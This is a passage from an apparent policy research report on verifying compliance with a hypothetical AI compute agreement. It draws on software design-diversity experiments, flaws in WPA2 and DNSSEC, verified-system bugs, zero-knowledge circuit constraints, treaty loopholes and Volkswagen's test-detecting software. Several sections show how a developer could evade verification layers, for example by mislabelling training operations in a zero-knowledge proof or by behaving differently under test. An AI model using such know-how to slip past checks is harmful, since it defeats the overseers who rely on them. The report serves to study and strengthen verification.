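Comparing programs' outputs can expose ambiguous wording in a specification, but not wording that is clear and wrong. If a sentence has two plausible readings, some teams will probably choose one and some the other, and their programs will give different outputs. The PODS researchers found their seven faults this way. If a sentence is clear but wrong, every competent team will implement the same error. Their programs will give the same wrong output and pass any test whose author took the expected answer from that sentence.

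| Source of the error | What the programs do | Does comparing them reveal it? | Do tests based on the specification reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programmer's mistake | One program differs from the rest | Yes, if an input triggers it | Yes, if a test triggers it |
| The same mistake by several programmers | A group differs from the rest | Yes, but a vote may choose the wrong answer | Yes, unless the tester makes the same mistake |
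| Ambiguous wording | The programs divide by interpretation | Yes, unless every team chose the same reading | Only if the tester reads it differently from the programmer |
| Clear wording that is wrong | All the programs agree | No | No, because the expected answer is wrong too |

Comparison can expose some omissions but not others. A program must produce an output for every input, so if the specification does not say what to do, the programmers must guess, and different guesses make their programs disagree. A legal definition usually comes with a default. In the earlier example, anything the agreement did not count was outside the total, so the builders of the chip certificates and network taps did not need to guess how to treat the generation of training data. An omission from such a definition behaves like a clear error, and comparing the layers would not expose it.

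The experiments could hardly have detected such an error. Knight and Leveson defined failure as any difference from the golden program, which followed the same requirements as the others. If the requirements had described the wrong conditions for launching an interceptor, and all 28 programs had implemented them faithfully, the researchers would have recorded a million successes. Similarly, the absence of specification faults at Iowa shows that the teams and the testers understood the document in the same way, but the document could still have specified the wrong behavior. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on diverse software may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

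Voas and Kassab, in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, came closest to testing agreed errors directly. They took five separately written programs for controlling traffic lights and, for each of 11 instructions, altered the result by the same amount in all five, as if the specification had been wrong at that point. Where most of the programs had originally agreed, the change altered the majority's answer in 23 per cent of cases. The figure does not measure how often real specifications are wrong, and Voas and Kassab acknowledged that they could not easily simulate an incomplete one.

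### What comparison can and cannot find

Back-to-back testing runs versions against each other to find faults. It saves effort because nobody has to work out the right answer to each test in advance. It found 31 of 33 faults in a rerun of PODS, but only 18 of 27 in some of the anti-missile programs. Bishop suggests that a difference in procedure explains part of the gap. The PODS researchers examined all three programs after any disagreement, whereas the other testers counted a fault as found only if a majority voted correctly against it, so two programs that shared a fault could outvote the correct one.

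Vouk and McAllister give a formula for the method's limits. Suppose that every version contains the same fault, which makes them all fail on a proportion p of inputs. When they fail, they all give the same wrong answer with probability γ. The chance that one random test reveals the fault is then:

P(detection) = p(1 − γ)

If p is 0.5 per cent and the wrong answers always differ somewhere (γ = 0), about 600 tests give a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the wrong answers match 99 per cent of the time, the same chance takes about 60,000 tests. If they always match, no number of tests will find the fault.

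Wrong answers are more likely to match when there are few possible answers. McAllister, Tai and Vouk (1987), in *Experiments in Fault Tolerant Software Reliability*, note that if a program can answer only yes or no, all wrong answers to the same question must be identical. The same is true of verdicts of "compliant" and "non-compliant", so two layers that both miss a violation will return the same verdict even if they missed it for unrelated reasons. Comparing the measurements behind the verdicts, such as operation counts or power use, would give more chances to find a disagreement between the layers. In the NASA experiment, checking more output variables helped detect more failures. But comparing measurements would not expose the developer that generated its training data separately, because all its measurements were consistent.

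The reference can also be wrong. The NASA researchers found a fault in their golden program while using it to judge the others, and had to add test cases for the function it mishandled. In PODS, an incorrect acceptance test had left a shared fault in the finished programs, which the researchers regarded as perfect. They found it only during the rerun, when they compared those programs with a newly corrected set. More testing of the usual kind might not have helped. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, and suggest that people who write tests may make the same errors as people who write programs.

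### From programs to verification layers

Verification layers differ from these programs in ways that help the Verifier. All 27 students worked on the same geometry problem from the same inputs, whereas the layers examine different evidence. The experiments also mostly tested whether a majority of versions would be right, rather than whether at least one would raise an alarm. Six of Knight and Leveson's programs and 27 of Ron and colleagues' never failed, so following up every disagreement would have exposed every recorded failure in both experiments.

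The results on shared mistakes apply more directly to the software inside the layers. If several suppliers used AI coding agents to write chip firmware, analyse network traffic and re-run segments of training, their products could contain the same errors even if the suppliers had no contact. Using different vendors did not prevent shared errors in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

Ambiguity may be harder to detect in a verification regime than it was in the laboratory, where the researchers gave every program the same input and compared the outputs automatically. Verification layers often measure different things, so a difference in interpretation will show up only if two of them classify the same activity and somebody compares the results. Suppose the agreement said only "training compute", and the team behind the chip certificates counted data generation while the team behind the network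 taps did not. For the developer that used 1.4 × 10^25 operations in all, the certificates would show a run above the threshold and the taps would show one of 8 × 10^24. The discrepancy would be obvious to an analyst who received both totals, but it could go unnoticed for years if each layer reported only to its own specialists.

Resolving the ambiguity would not necessarily close the gap. At UCLA and Iowa, the coordinator sent every answer to all the teams, which removed differences between the programs whether or not the answer was right. Similarly, if the parties to an agreement defined "training compute" to exclude data generation, the useful discrepancy between the certificates and the taps would disappear.

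These experiments cannot give a failure rate for a real regime. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail, such as software that lives depend on. A similar problem would arise for an AI agreement, because there might be too few known violations to show whether the layers miss them independently.

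The experiments also had no adversary. Their inputs came from random generators, flight simulations and lists of special cases, and no programmer gained anything if a fault survived. A Prover would usually have to discover a shared programming mistake before exploiting it. The Verifier could make that harder by keeping its software secret, but it could not keep the definition secret.

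## Flaws found in deployed standards and in systems that had been proved correct

Testing cannot expose an error that the programs and the tests both inherited from the specification. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input instead of a sample, but it starts from the same specification. Researchers have found serious flaws in internet standards that many companies had implemented faithfully. Other researchers had already proved part of one of these standards secure.

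### What a proof establishes

In formal verification, developers write a specification in a mathematical language, and a computer checks a proof that their program satisfies it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides such a specification into the properties the system must have and the assumptions it makes about its surroundings, such as the network. The proof shows that the program has those properties if the assumptions hold. It does not show that these are the properties people wanted, or that none are missing. Developers usually judge that by reading the specification, which is often shorter and simpler than the program.

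A zero-knowledge proof shows that secret data meets a condition. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in SNARKs, the family of short proofs that includes the zkSNARK. The prover and verifier first agree on a relation R, a condition that a pair of inputs either meets or fails. The input x is public, and the input w, called the witness, is secret. The proof convinces the verifier that the prover knows a w for which (x, w) satisfies R, and reveals nothing more about w. For example, x could be the hash of a document and w the document itself, and R could require that w has that hash and contains fewer than 1,000 words. A valid proof would then show that the document is under the word limit without revealing its contents.

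A proof system is sound if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. "False" here means false according to R, so if R is looser than people intended, a sound system will accept proofs about cases they would have rejected.

### A rule missing from the Wi-Fi standard

WPA2 is the part of the Wi-Fi standard that protects most wireless connections. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. The device then installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. It combines the key with a counter that starts at zero and rises with every message. If the device uses the same key and counter value for two messages, an eavesdropper may be able to decrypt them.

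Because radio messages sometimes get lost, the standard allows the access point to repeat the message that triggers key installation. A device that received this message twice installed the same key twice, which reset the counter to zero. This could happen by accident on a noisy connection, but in 2017 the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within range could also cause it. They called the attack KRACK, short for "key reinstallation attack". Depending on the type of encryption, an attacker could read traffic or insert false data, according to *Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) handshake traffic can be manipulated* (2017), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

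The flaw was at least twelve years old and lay in the standard itself, so any correct implementation was likely to have it. The first tests found some variant of it in Android, Linux, Windows and OpenBSD and in products from Apple, Linksys and MediaTek. *How will vulnerabilities in existing devices be fixed?*, from the industry body Wi-Fi Alliance, pointed out that many home routers were unaffected because the main weakness was in the devices that connect to them. Linux and Android 6 were the worst affected, apparently because a remark in the standard suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it. When their software installed the key a second time, it used the zeros that had replaced the key in memory. Some users had noticed this earlier but thought it was a harmless bug because they didn't realise that an attacker could trigger it.

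Vanhoef found the flaw while checking a claim about OpenBSD's code for a different paper. He noticed the instruction that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program ran it twice. At first he thought he had found separate mistakes in several products. He became convinced the standard was to blame only after contacting the vendors and learning how many products had the same problem.

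In 2005, five researchers published a proof that the same exchange of messages keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. Both results still hold, since an attacker using KRACK never learns the key and cannot impersonate either side during the exchange. But the researchers' model did not include the installation of the key, so the proof could not rule out installing it twice. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that "definitions really, really matter" in formal analysis when he discussed the 2005 work in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017).

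Vendors could patch their products quickly because patched devices still worked with unpatched ones. Fixing the standard took longer. The IEEE, the engineering body that maintains it, added a rule against reinstalling a key that was already in use. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could get around this rule by making a device switch to a new key and then back to the old one. The practical danger was small because the method worked only on keys for messages broadcast to a whole network, but the IEEE had to revise the standard again.

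Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first formal model detailed enough to include KRACK. They confirmed that the attacks appeared in the model without the countermeasures, then proved that with certain countermeasures added, the keys stay secret and the attacks no longer work. This proof is more informative than the 2005 proof because it covers more of what a device does, but the researchers knew which flaw to look for.

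### A DNS requirement that every product followed

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers look up the addresses for users, and an extension called DNSSEC lets resolvers check digital signatures to confirm that the answers are genuine. A domain may have several keys, so each signature carries a short tag to identify the right one, but two keys can have the same tag. To avoid rejecting a genuine answer, the standard required resolvers to try every key with a matching tag, and a later document recommended trying every signature as well. The number of checks can therefore grow as the number of keys times the number of signatures.

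In *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (2024), Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues showed that a hostile domain could use these rules to overwhelm a resolver with a single answer, an attack they named KeyTrap. The requirement to try every key dated from 1999 and had been in the code of BIND9, a popular resolver, since 2000. All 11 server programs they tested were vulnerable, and the operators of four large public services, including Google and Cloudflare, confirmed that theirs were too.

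Developing the products separately affected how badly each one failed but did not prevent any of them from failing. A single DNS response stalled dnsmasq for two seconds and BIND9 for 16 hours, because BIND9 also had an inefficient way of choosing the next key. Knot, another resolver, stalled for only 51 seconds because it limited how many keys it would store, which its developers regarded as a bug.

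Unlike the WPA2 standard, the DNSSEC standard omitted nothing here. It contained a clear instruction, included for a good reason, and competent teams followed it. Comparing the resolvers' answers would not have revealed the problem, because they all eventually reached the same result.

Heftrig and colleagues started from the text of the standards and then tested the products. Specialists already knew that different keys could share a tag, and some had worried about it, but nobody had demonstrated a practical attack and vendors did not act. Shared tags rarely occur in normal use, and Heftrig and colleagues found only two domains with them among a million popular ones. However, an attacker can deliberately create any number of keys with the same tag.

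The repair also depended on how the patches defined the work to be limited. Heftrig and colleagues told vendors about the problem in November 2023 and worked with a group of 31 specialists on patches. The first patches limited the number of *failed* signature checks. Heftrig and colleagues defeated them with work that did not count towards the limit, such as successful checks. The first patch to withstand every version of the attack also capped the total number of checks for the type of request that had defeated the earlier limits. Vendors planned to release their patches in early 2024. All the patches break the standard in some respect, because they make resolvers give up sooner than it allows. Heftrig and colleagues concluded that preventing the attacks completely would require revising the standard.

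### Bugs around verified programs

Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with computer-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and must stay consistent if messages go missing or, in some cases, if a server crashes. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols that coordinate the servers, which the proofs covered, and found none. They found many such errors in mature systems without proofs, so the proofs were worthwhile.

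They found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part of a system to the network and the disk. In Chapar, for example, the verified part assumed a reliable network, but the shim layer sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Three more bugs were in the verification tools, two of which could have led the tools to approve incorrect programs. The other two were in specifications.

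One specification bug concerned repeated requests. If a customer's computer gets no reply to a payment request, it may send the request again, and the system should still make only one payment. IronFleet's program had a safeguard against carrying out the same request twice, but its specification did not require one. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification.

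IronFleet's developers confirmed the result but did not agree that it was a bug. They had set out to prove linearizability, which they understood not to include carrying out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues argued that most people who build on such a system would expect that guarantee. The developers added a comment to the code explaining what the specification left out. The proof could not settle this disagreement about what the specification should have required.

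The other specification bug was in a sample program for Chapar. A check was meant to confirm that a photo had arrived before the post announcing it, but it looked for the post instead. The program had already found the post, so the check could never fail.

Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that disables parts of a verified program and reports whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be incomplete. The tool can reveal a safeguard that the programmers built without being required to, as in IronFleet, but not one that neither they nor the people who wrote the specification thought of.

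Three systems are too few to show how common each kind of bug is. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a more recent piece by the testing company Antithesis, describes formal specifications as rarely complete, citing Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Antithesis sells an alternative to relying on such specifications, so its opinion deserves less weight than the earlier study.

### Missing constraints in zero-knowledge proofs

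To use a SNARK, developers usually have to express the relation R as an arithmetic circuit, a set of equations, called constraints, that the public and secret data must satisfy. Suppose a proof needs the square root of 9. Having the prover supply the root takes less computation than calculating it in the circuit, so the developer lets the prover supply a number r and adds the constraint r² = 9. Without that constraint, a dishonest prover could supply any number. The constraint still allows both 3 and −3, so the circuit needs another one if the developer wants only the positive root.

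Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, mostly from security audits between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those were missing or insufficient constraints. Most of the other 42 were in the software that generates and checks proofs or in the applications built around it.

The largest group of circuit flaws, 34, came from mistakes in translating ordinary program logic into equations. Another 25 came from failing to restrict the inputs. Sometimes a developer left out a restriction to save computation, expecting another part of the system to enforce it. Similar mistakes could occur in layered verification if each layer's designers assumed another layer would perform a particular check.

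The developers generally knew what they wanted to prove but did not write enough equations to express it, so most of these flaws were not definitional gaps. Chaliasos and colleagues attributed only four of the 99 to bad circuit or protocol design, and they excluded general errors of logic, so their figures do not show how often developers choose the wrong statement to prove. Either kind of flaw has much the same effect on the person checking a proof, though. The mathematics guarantees only what the circuit contains, and everyone who relies on a faulty circuit will accept the same invalid claims.

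A few flaws did spread from a shared text. Chaliasos and colleagues cite Frozen Heart, which arose because the academic papers that introduced certain proof systems described them incompletely, and programmers who worked from those papers made serious errors.

Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly reported malicious attack on a SNARK system. But they warned that attacks may be hard to notice in systems that use the proofs for privacy, because the proofs hide the data that would reveal an attack.

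### A proof about training compute

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a declared training run used fewer than X operations. The example here is hypothetical, since proving a whole frontier run would have been far too expensive at the overhead that Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025. Let X be 10^25. The public data x consists of X and the hashes of the finished model and of a log. The witness w is the model and the log itself, in which each entry lists some steps of computation, the number of operations they took and a label such as "training" or "inference". The relation R holds if:

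1. the model and the log match their published hashes;
2. carrying out the steps in the log produces the model;
3. the operations in all entries labelled "training" add up to less than X.

The developer described earlier used 8 × 10^24 operations for training and another 6 × 10^24 to generate the training texts. It labels the first job "training" and the second "inference", as the agreement's definition requires. The training total is below X, so R holds and the developer can produce a valid proof. The proof does not contain the combined total of 1.4 × 10^25.

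The proof also does not reveal that the second job took place, because a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide everything except the truth of R. A Verifier that accepted the proof in place of the developer's declarations would lose the clue that might have made an auditor ask questions.

R's second weakness is that it does not check the labels. A dishonest developer could do all 1.4 × 10^25 operations in a single training run, label some of them "inference" and still produce a valid proof. This is a missing constraint, a flaw that Chaliasos and colleagues often found. The table shows how two changes to R would affect each developer.

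| What R counts | Developer with one training run of 1.4 × 10^25 operations | Developer that generates its training data separately |
|---|---|---|
| Entries labelled "training", with no check on the labels | Can prove compliance by using false labels | Can prove compliance with true labels |
| All steps that adjust the model's weights | Cannot prove compliance | Can prove compliance |
| Those steps and the ones that generated the training data | Cannot prove compliance | Cannot prove compliance |

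An auditor could discover the need for the first change by comparing the circuit with the agreement's definition of training. That comparison would not reveal a need for the second, because the circuit would already match the agreement. The parties would have to decide that generating data should count, which is a legal question rather than one about the proof.

The second change would also be harder to write, because R would have to trace each training text to the job that produced it, including texts bought from another company with its own logs. R can count only what is in the log, so the Verifier would still need other evidence, such as records from network taps, to learn whether the developer left a job out.

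### Accidental flaws in public texts

The designers of WPA2 and DNSSEC had no reason to want these flaws. A government negotiating an AI agreement might prefer a definition that leaves out work it plans to do, and it may know more about that work than the other side does. Definitional gaps could therefore be more common in such agreements than accidental flaws are in technical standards. These cases can't be used to estimate how common either is, because they include only flaws that somebody found.

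Finding these flaws depended on open access. Anyone could read the standards, Vanhoef was looking at OpenBSD's published code, and Heftrig and colleagues could run the products in their own laboratory. Even so, the WPA2 flaw lasted at least 12 years and the DNSSEC flaw about 24 years after it first appeared in a product. Outsiders could study an AI agreement's definitions in the same way if governments published them. They would be much less likely to find a fault in a confidential technical annex or in secret monitoring software.

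A flaw in an AI agreement would probably be harder to repair too. After Heftrig and colleagues showed that one answer could stall a resolver for hours, the vendors agreed that they had a problem, and they could depart from the standard without anyone's permission. Amending an AI agreement would require the Prover's consent, and the Prover might deny that there was a gap, much as IronFleet's developers did.

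## Treaty and regulatory cases in which conduct stayed outside the definition

Treaties and regulations resemble an AI agreement more closely than software standards do. Interested parties negotiate the definitions, several kinds of check rely on them, and somebody usually gains if an activity falls outside them. People tend to use the word "loophole" for three situations in which a treaty or regulation fails. In lawful avoidance, the conduct is outside the wording, and the party may say so openly. In a disputed reading, the parties disagree about whether the wording covers the conduct. In fraud, the wording covers the conduct and the party hides it. Only lawful avoidance is purely a gap in the definition, though a single case can involve more than one of the three.

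### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The model safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1971, starts with an equally broad commitment, but its detailed procedures are narrower. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history of the reforms that followed the Iraqi case, describes three limits. Most procedures applied only to uranium pure enough for fuel or enrichment. States had to report nuclear material but not the equipment for processing it. They did not have to send the IAEA the design of a new facility until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it.

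All the routine checks followed these limits. Inspectors measured material at "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state had agreed on in advance, all within declared facilities, and compared the results with the state's records. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but doing so came to seem confrontational and to require compelling evidence. There may also have been a tacit assumption that national intelligence services would find any secret programme and tell the IAEA where to look.

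Inspectors regularly visited Al Tuwaitha, an Iraqi research centre with two declared reactors and a fuel laboratory. Iraq secretly separated plutonium and enriched uranium in other buildings on the same site, and built much larger plants elsewhere. The Washington Institute, a think tank, counts thirty sites with nuclear activities. Iraq had declared nuclear material at only one of them.

Concealing nuclear material broke Iraq's agreement, so the core of the programme was fraud. But Iraq had no duty to report much of the work that supported it:

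- It produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate at Al Qaim, which was not pure enough to come under the main reporting rules.
- It made magnet parts and centrifuge rotors for enrichment without using any nuclear material.
- It was building large plants at Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer, but had not reached the point of bringing in nuclear material, so the 180-day rule did not yet clearly apply.
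- It imported specialised equipment that neither Iraq nor the suppliers had to report to the IAEA.

Any of these activities might have led inspectors to the forbidden ones. A gap in what a state must report can therefore help it hide a violation, even if the ban itself has no gap.

The checks did not uncover the programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Before the war, other governments had tracked and intercepted Iraq's secret purchases of centrifuge equipment, but they gave the IAEA no evidence about particular locations. At least one had suspected the site at Al Tarmiya, though according to the *Review*, it is unclear whether the IAEA could have followed up that suspicion under its ordinary rules. Intelligence, the layer least tied to the shared definition, found some of the evidence, but the inspectors had no easy way to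 use it.

The first of two repairs came in February 1992, when the Board confirmed that the IAEA had both the right and the duty to check that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that this was a reading of the existing agreement and did not require a new one. It proved useful later that year, when samples from a North Korean plant indicated that the country had extracted plutonium from spent fuel several times, not just once as it had told the IAEA. North Korea's agreement followed the same model as Iraq's, so some of the failure in Iraq must have come from habit rather than the agreement's text.

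Other inspection powers did require new consent. In May 1997, about six years after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on their nuclear work from uranium mines to waste, including some manufacturing and exports. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site and take environmental samples elsewhere. The negotiators had to compromise, and the protocol's equipment lists omit anything that also has non-nuclear uses. Joining is also voluntary. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had joined. Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico had not, although each had more than one nuclear facility.

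### Iran and the date for declaring a new plant

The Board had also tried to close the 180-day gap in 1992. The model agreement requires a state to provide design information "as early as possible" before it brings nuclear material into a new facility. Code 3.1 of a supplementary document, the subsidiary arrangements, turns this phrase into a deadline. The Board decided that the deadline should be when a state decides to build. Iran accepted this modified Code 3.1 in February 2003. In March 2007 its government announced that it was suspending the change in response to new UN sanctions, as World Nuclear News reported in *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. The government said it would return to the 180-day rule.

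The deadline for declaring a new plant affects every check on it. Before that deadline, inspectors have no design to compare the building with and no routine right to enter. A satellite may photograph the construction, but the picture alone does not show that the state has broken a rule.

In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant in a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it only a few days earlier. That notice was years too late under the modified code, but Iran could argue that it was early under the old one, because the plant did not yet contain nuclear material.

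Lawyers disagreed about which version applied. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), argued that Iran had broken its obligations even if it had decided to build the plant after March 2007, because a state cannot change its subsidiary arrangements without the IAEA's agreement. The legal scholar Dan Joyner replied that the arrangements might not be legally binding, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010). Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the change, which New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards* disputes as an argument.

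Six months before the announcement about Qom, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) had already taken a position between these views. It describes Iran's conduct as inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements, but says it would be difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, since the IAEA had treated the 180-day rule as adequate for some 22 years. The Board had closed the gap by reinterpreting a vague phrase that remained in the agreement, so Iran could go back to the earlier interpretation.

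Iran applied the modified code again under the nuclear deal of 2015 and stopped in 2021. In June 2026, 34 years after first changing the deadline, the IAEA's Board passed the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The resolution stressed Iran's "legal obligation to implement modified Code 3.1".

By then the disagreement had shifted mainly from when Iran should declare a plant to whether inspectors could visit it. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that 17 months later Iran had still not let inspectors in. The IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's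 *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. Iran had argued in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable", as the IAEA (2026) reported to its Board. A better definition of a new facility would not give inspectors access, because Iran has already declared the plant.

### A counting rule that survived a challenge

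The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990, limited five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals. According to the US government's analysis of Article III, the treaty's counting rule, every battle tank, armoured combat vehicle, artillery piece, combat aircraft and attack helicopter in the area counted toward the limits unless it fell under one of seven exceptions, such as belonging to a historical collection or awaiting export. States exchanged data on their forces, and inspectors visited declared sites.

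On the day of signature, the Soviet Union submitted data that left out more than 6,000 items. It had transferred three army divisions to its coastal defence and naval infantry forces, and maintained that the treaty did not cover equipment in such units. In February 1991 it agreed to count some of the disputed equipment, but almost 5,500 items remained in dispute. The disagreement was over what the treaty covered rather than a concealed violation, since the Soviet Union gave the other signatories figures for the equipment but refused to count it towards the limits.

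The wording put the Soviet negotiators in a weak position because none of the seven exceptions mentioned naval infantry or coastal defence, and the Americans argued that a state claiming an exemption had to prove it. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading. The US government could also refuse to submit the treaty to the Senate until the matter was settled. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, President Gorbachev ordered his chief of staff, General Moiseyev, "not to come home without this problem being resolved" when Moiseyev went to Washington in May 1991.

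The two sides settled the dispute on 14 June 1991, less than seven months after signature. According to another American document, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the Soviet Union agreed to give up an additional 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces to offset the equipment in its naval infantry and coastal defence forces. Neither government formally abandoned its interpretation of Article III. The drafters invented a phrase, equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", that avoided stating whether the treaty limited that equipment. However, the Soviet Union accepted that in future equipment would normally count whichever unit held it.

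The settlement still used the treaty's definitions. The Soviet Union could keep in service 753 armoured vehicles that it would otherwise have had to give up, by removing the seats from one side and welding ammunition racks in their place, which turned them into a type the treaty did not count. Another 1,701 armoured personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces received a separate limit and stayed out of the main total.

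Even so, the rule largely held, partly because of how it treated omissions. Article III counted every weapon that did not fit an exception, so it covered even a kind of military unit that the drafters had forgotten. The hypothetical AI agreement instead exempts whatever its drafters forgot. A rule modeled on Article III would count every operation on a large cluster unless the developer could justify an exemption. The developer that generated its training data separately would have to explain why that work should not count.

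The CFE drafters anticipated that exceptions could also become loopholes, so they required exemptions to be consistent with a state's normal practice. The American analysis gives the example of a state that had always kept about 50 tanks for research and then claimed 500. A state that reported unusually high numbers of exempt items in more than two successive years could also be required to explain them to a joint commission.

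The rule also had the advantage of covering tanks and guns, which are much easier to count than computer operations. The treaty still had problems with other definitions. *Declared Site Access* recounts that in September 1992 an American inspection team went to a Russian regiment to test Russia's view of what a "declared site" included. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

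### A ban based on purpose and inspections based on lists

Article III provided for new kinds of unit but still relied on a list of weapons. The central ban of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works without a list by treating any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and is held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers a new poison as soon as a chemist invents it for use in war.

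Routine verification instead relies on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, in an annex to the convention. States must declare certain activities involving these chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations. Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them.

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, before the convention took effect, but the convention's schedules did not list them. Keeping them as weapons was illegal, but states had no specific duty to include them in routine declarations. They became widely known in March 2018, when someone used one to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of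 Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, confirmed the use of a Novichok.

In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1. The member states agreed on 27 November 2019, in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and the change took effect on 7 June 2020. At the same meeting they added a second group of nerve agents, the carbamates. Novichoks came under routine declarations 27 months after the attack and 23 years after the convention took effect. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* describes this as the first change to the treaty and a difficult one to negotiate. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), regards it as an important example of cooperation while states were openly accusing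 each other of breaking the convention.

An earlier listing might not have prevented the attack. A state hiding a chemical weapon would be unlikely to declare it just because a schedule listed it. Listing does more to clarify what honest states and laboratories must do, and it gives inspectors a reason to ask about particular chemicals.

The convention's ban depends on a chemical's purpose, while its routine declarations depend on a list. The AI example used one definition for both. When the list proved incomplete, governments could still condemn the attack as a violation, whereas the developer in the AI example broke no rule by generating data. However, a ban based on purpose doesn't help inspectors choose which sites to visit routinely, and establishing what a chemical is for is harder than checking whether it is on a list.

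### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Car emissions rules also combined a broad prohibition with a narrow test. In the United States, a new diesel car had to keep its nitrogen oxide emissions within a legal limit during a standard laboratory test. The law separately banned "defeat devices", which make emission controls less effective in normal driving.

Several checks relied on laboratory procedures of this kind. Manufacturers tested new cars before sale and owners' cars afterwards, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) itself tested a few dozen vehicles a year. European regulators also used laboratory tests to approve cars. Neither the manufacturers' tests of owners' cars nor the EPA's surveillance tests showed a problem with Volkswagen's diesels.

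Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The car turned its emission controls on fully only during a test. On the road it could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

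Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned them to study three European diesels (a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5). Their results led the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

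This was fraud, since the law plainly prohibited the software. It resembles a definitional gap only in its effect on the checks. More laboratory tests or more accurate instruments would have produced the same reassuring results, because the software responded to the procedure the tests shared. A road measurement could expose it because the car was outside the conditions the software was written to recognise.

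The ban on defeat devices gave regulators a legal basis for acting on the discovery. If the law had required only that cars pass the laboratory test, Volkswagen could have argued that its cars complied. Because the ban addressed a device's purpose or effect, it covered conduct that the numerical test missed, but regulators needed a different kind of measurement before they could apply it.

The oldest affected models dated from 2009, so the deception lasted about six years. The first regulatory response came a week after it was exposed, on 25 September 2015, when the EPA told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. The European Union began requiring road tests for new types of car in 2017.

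### Chips designed to fall below a threshold

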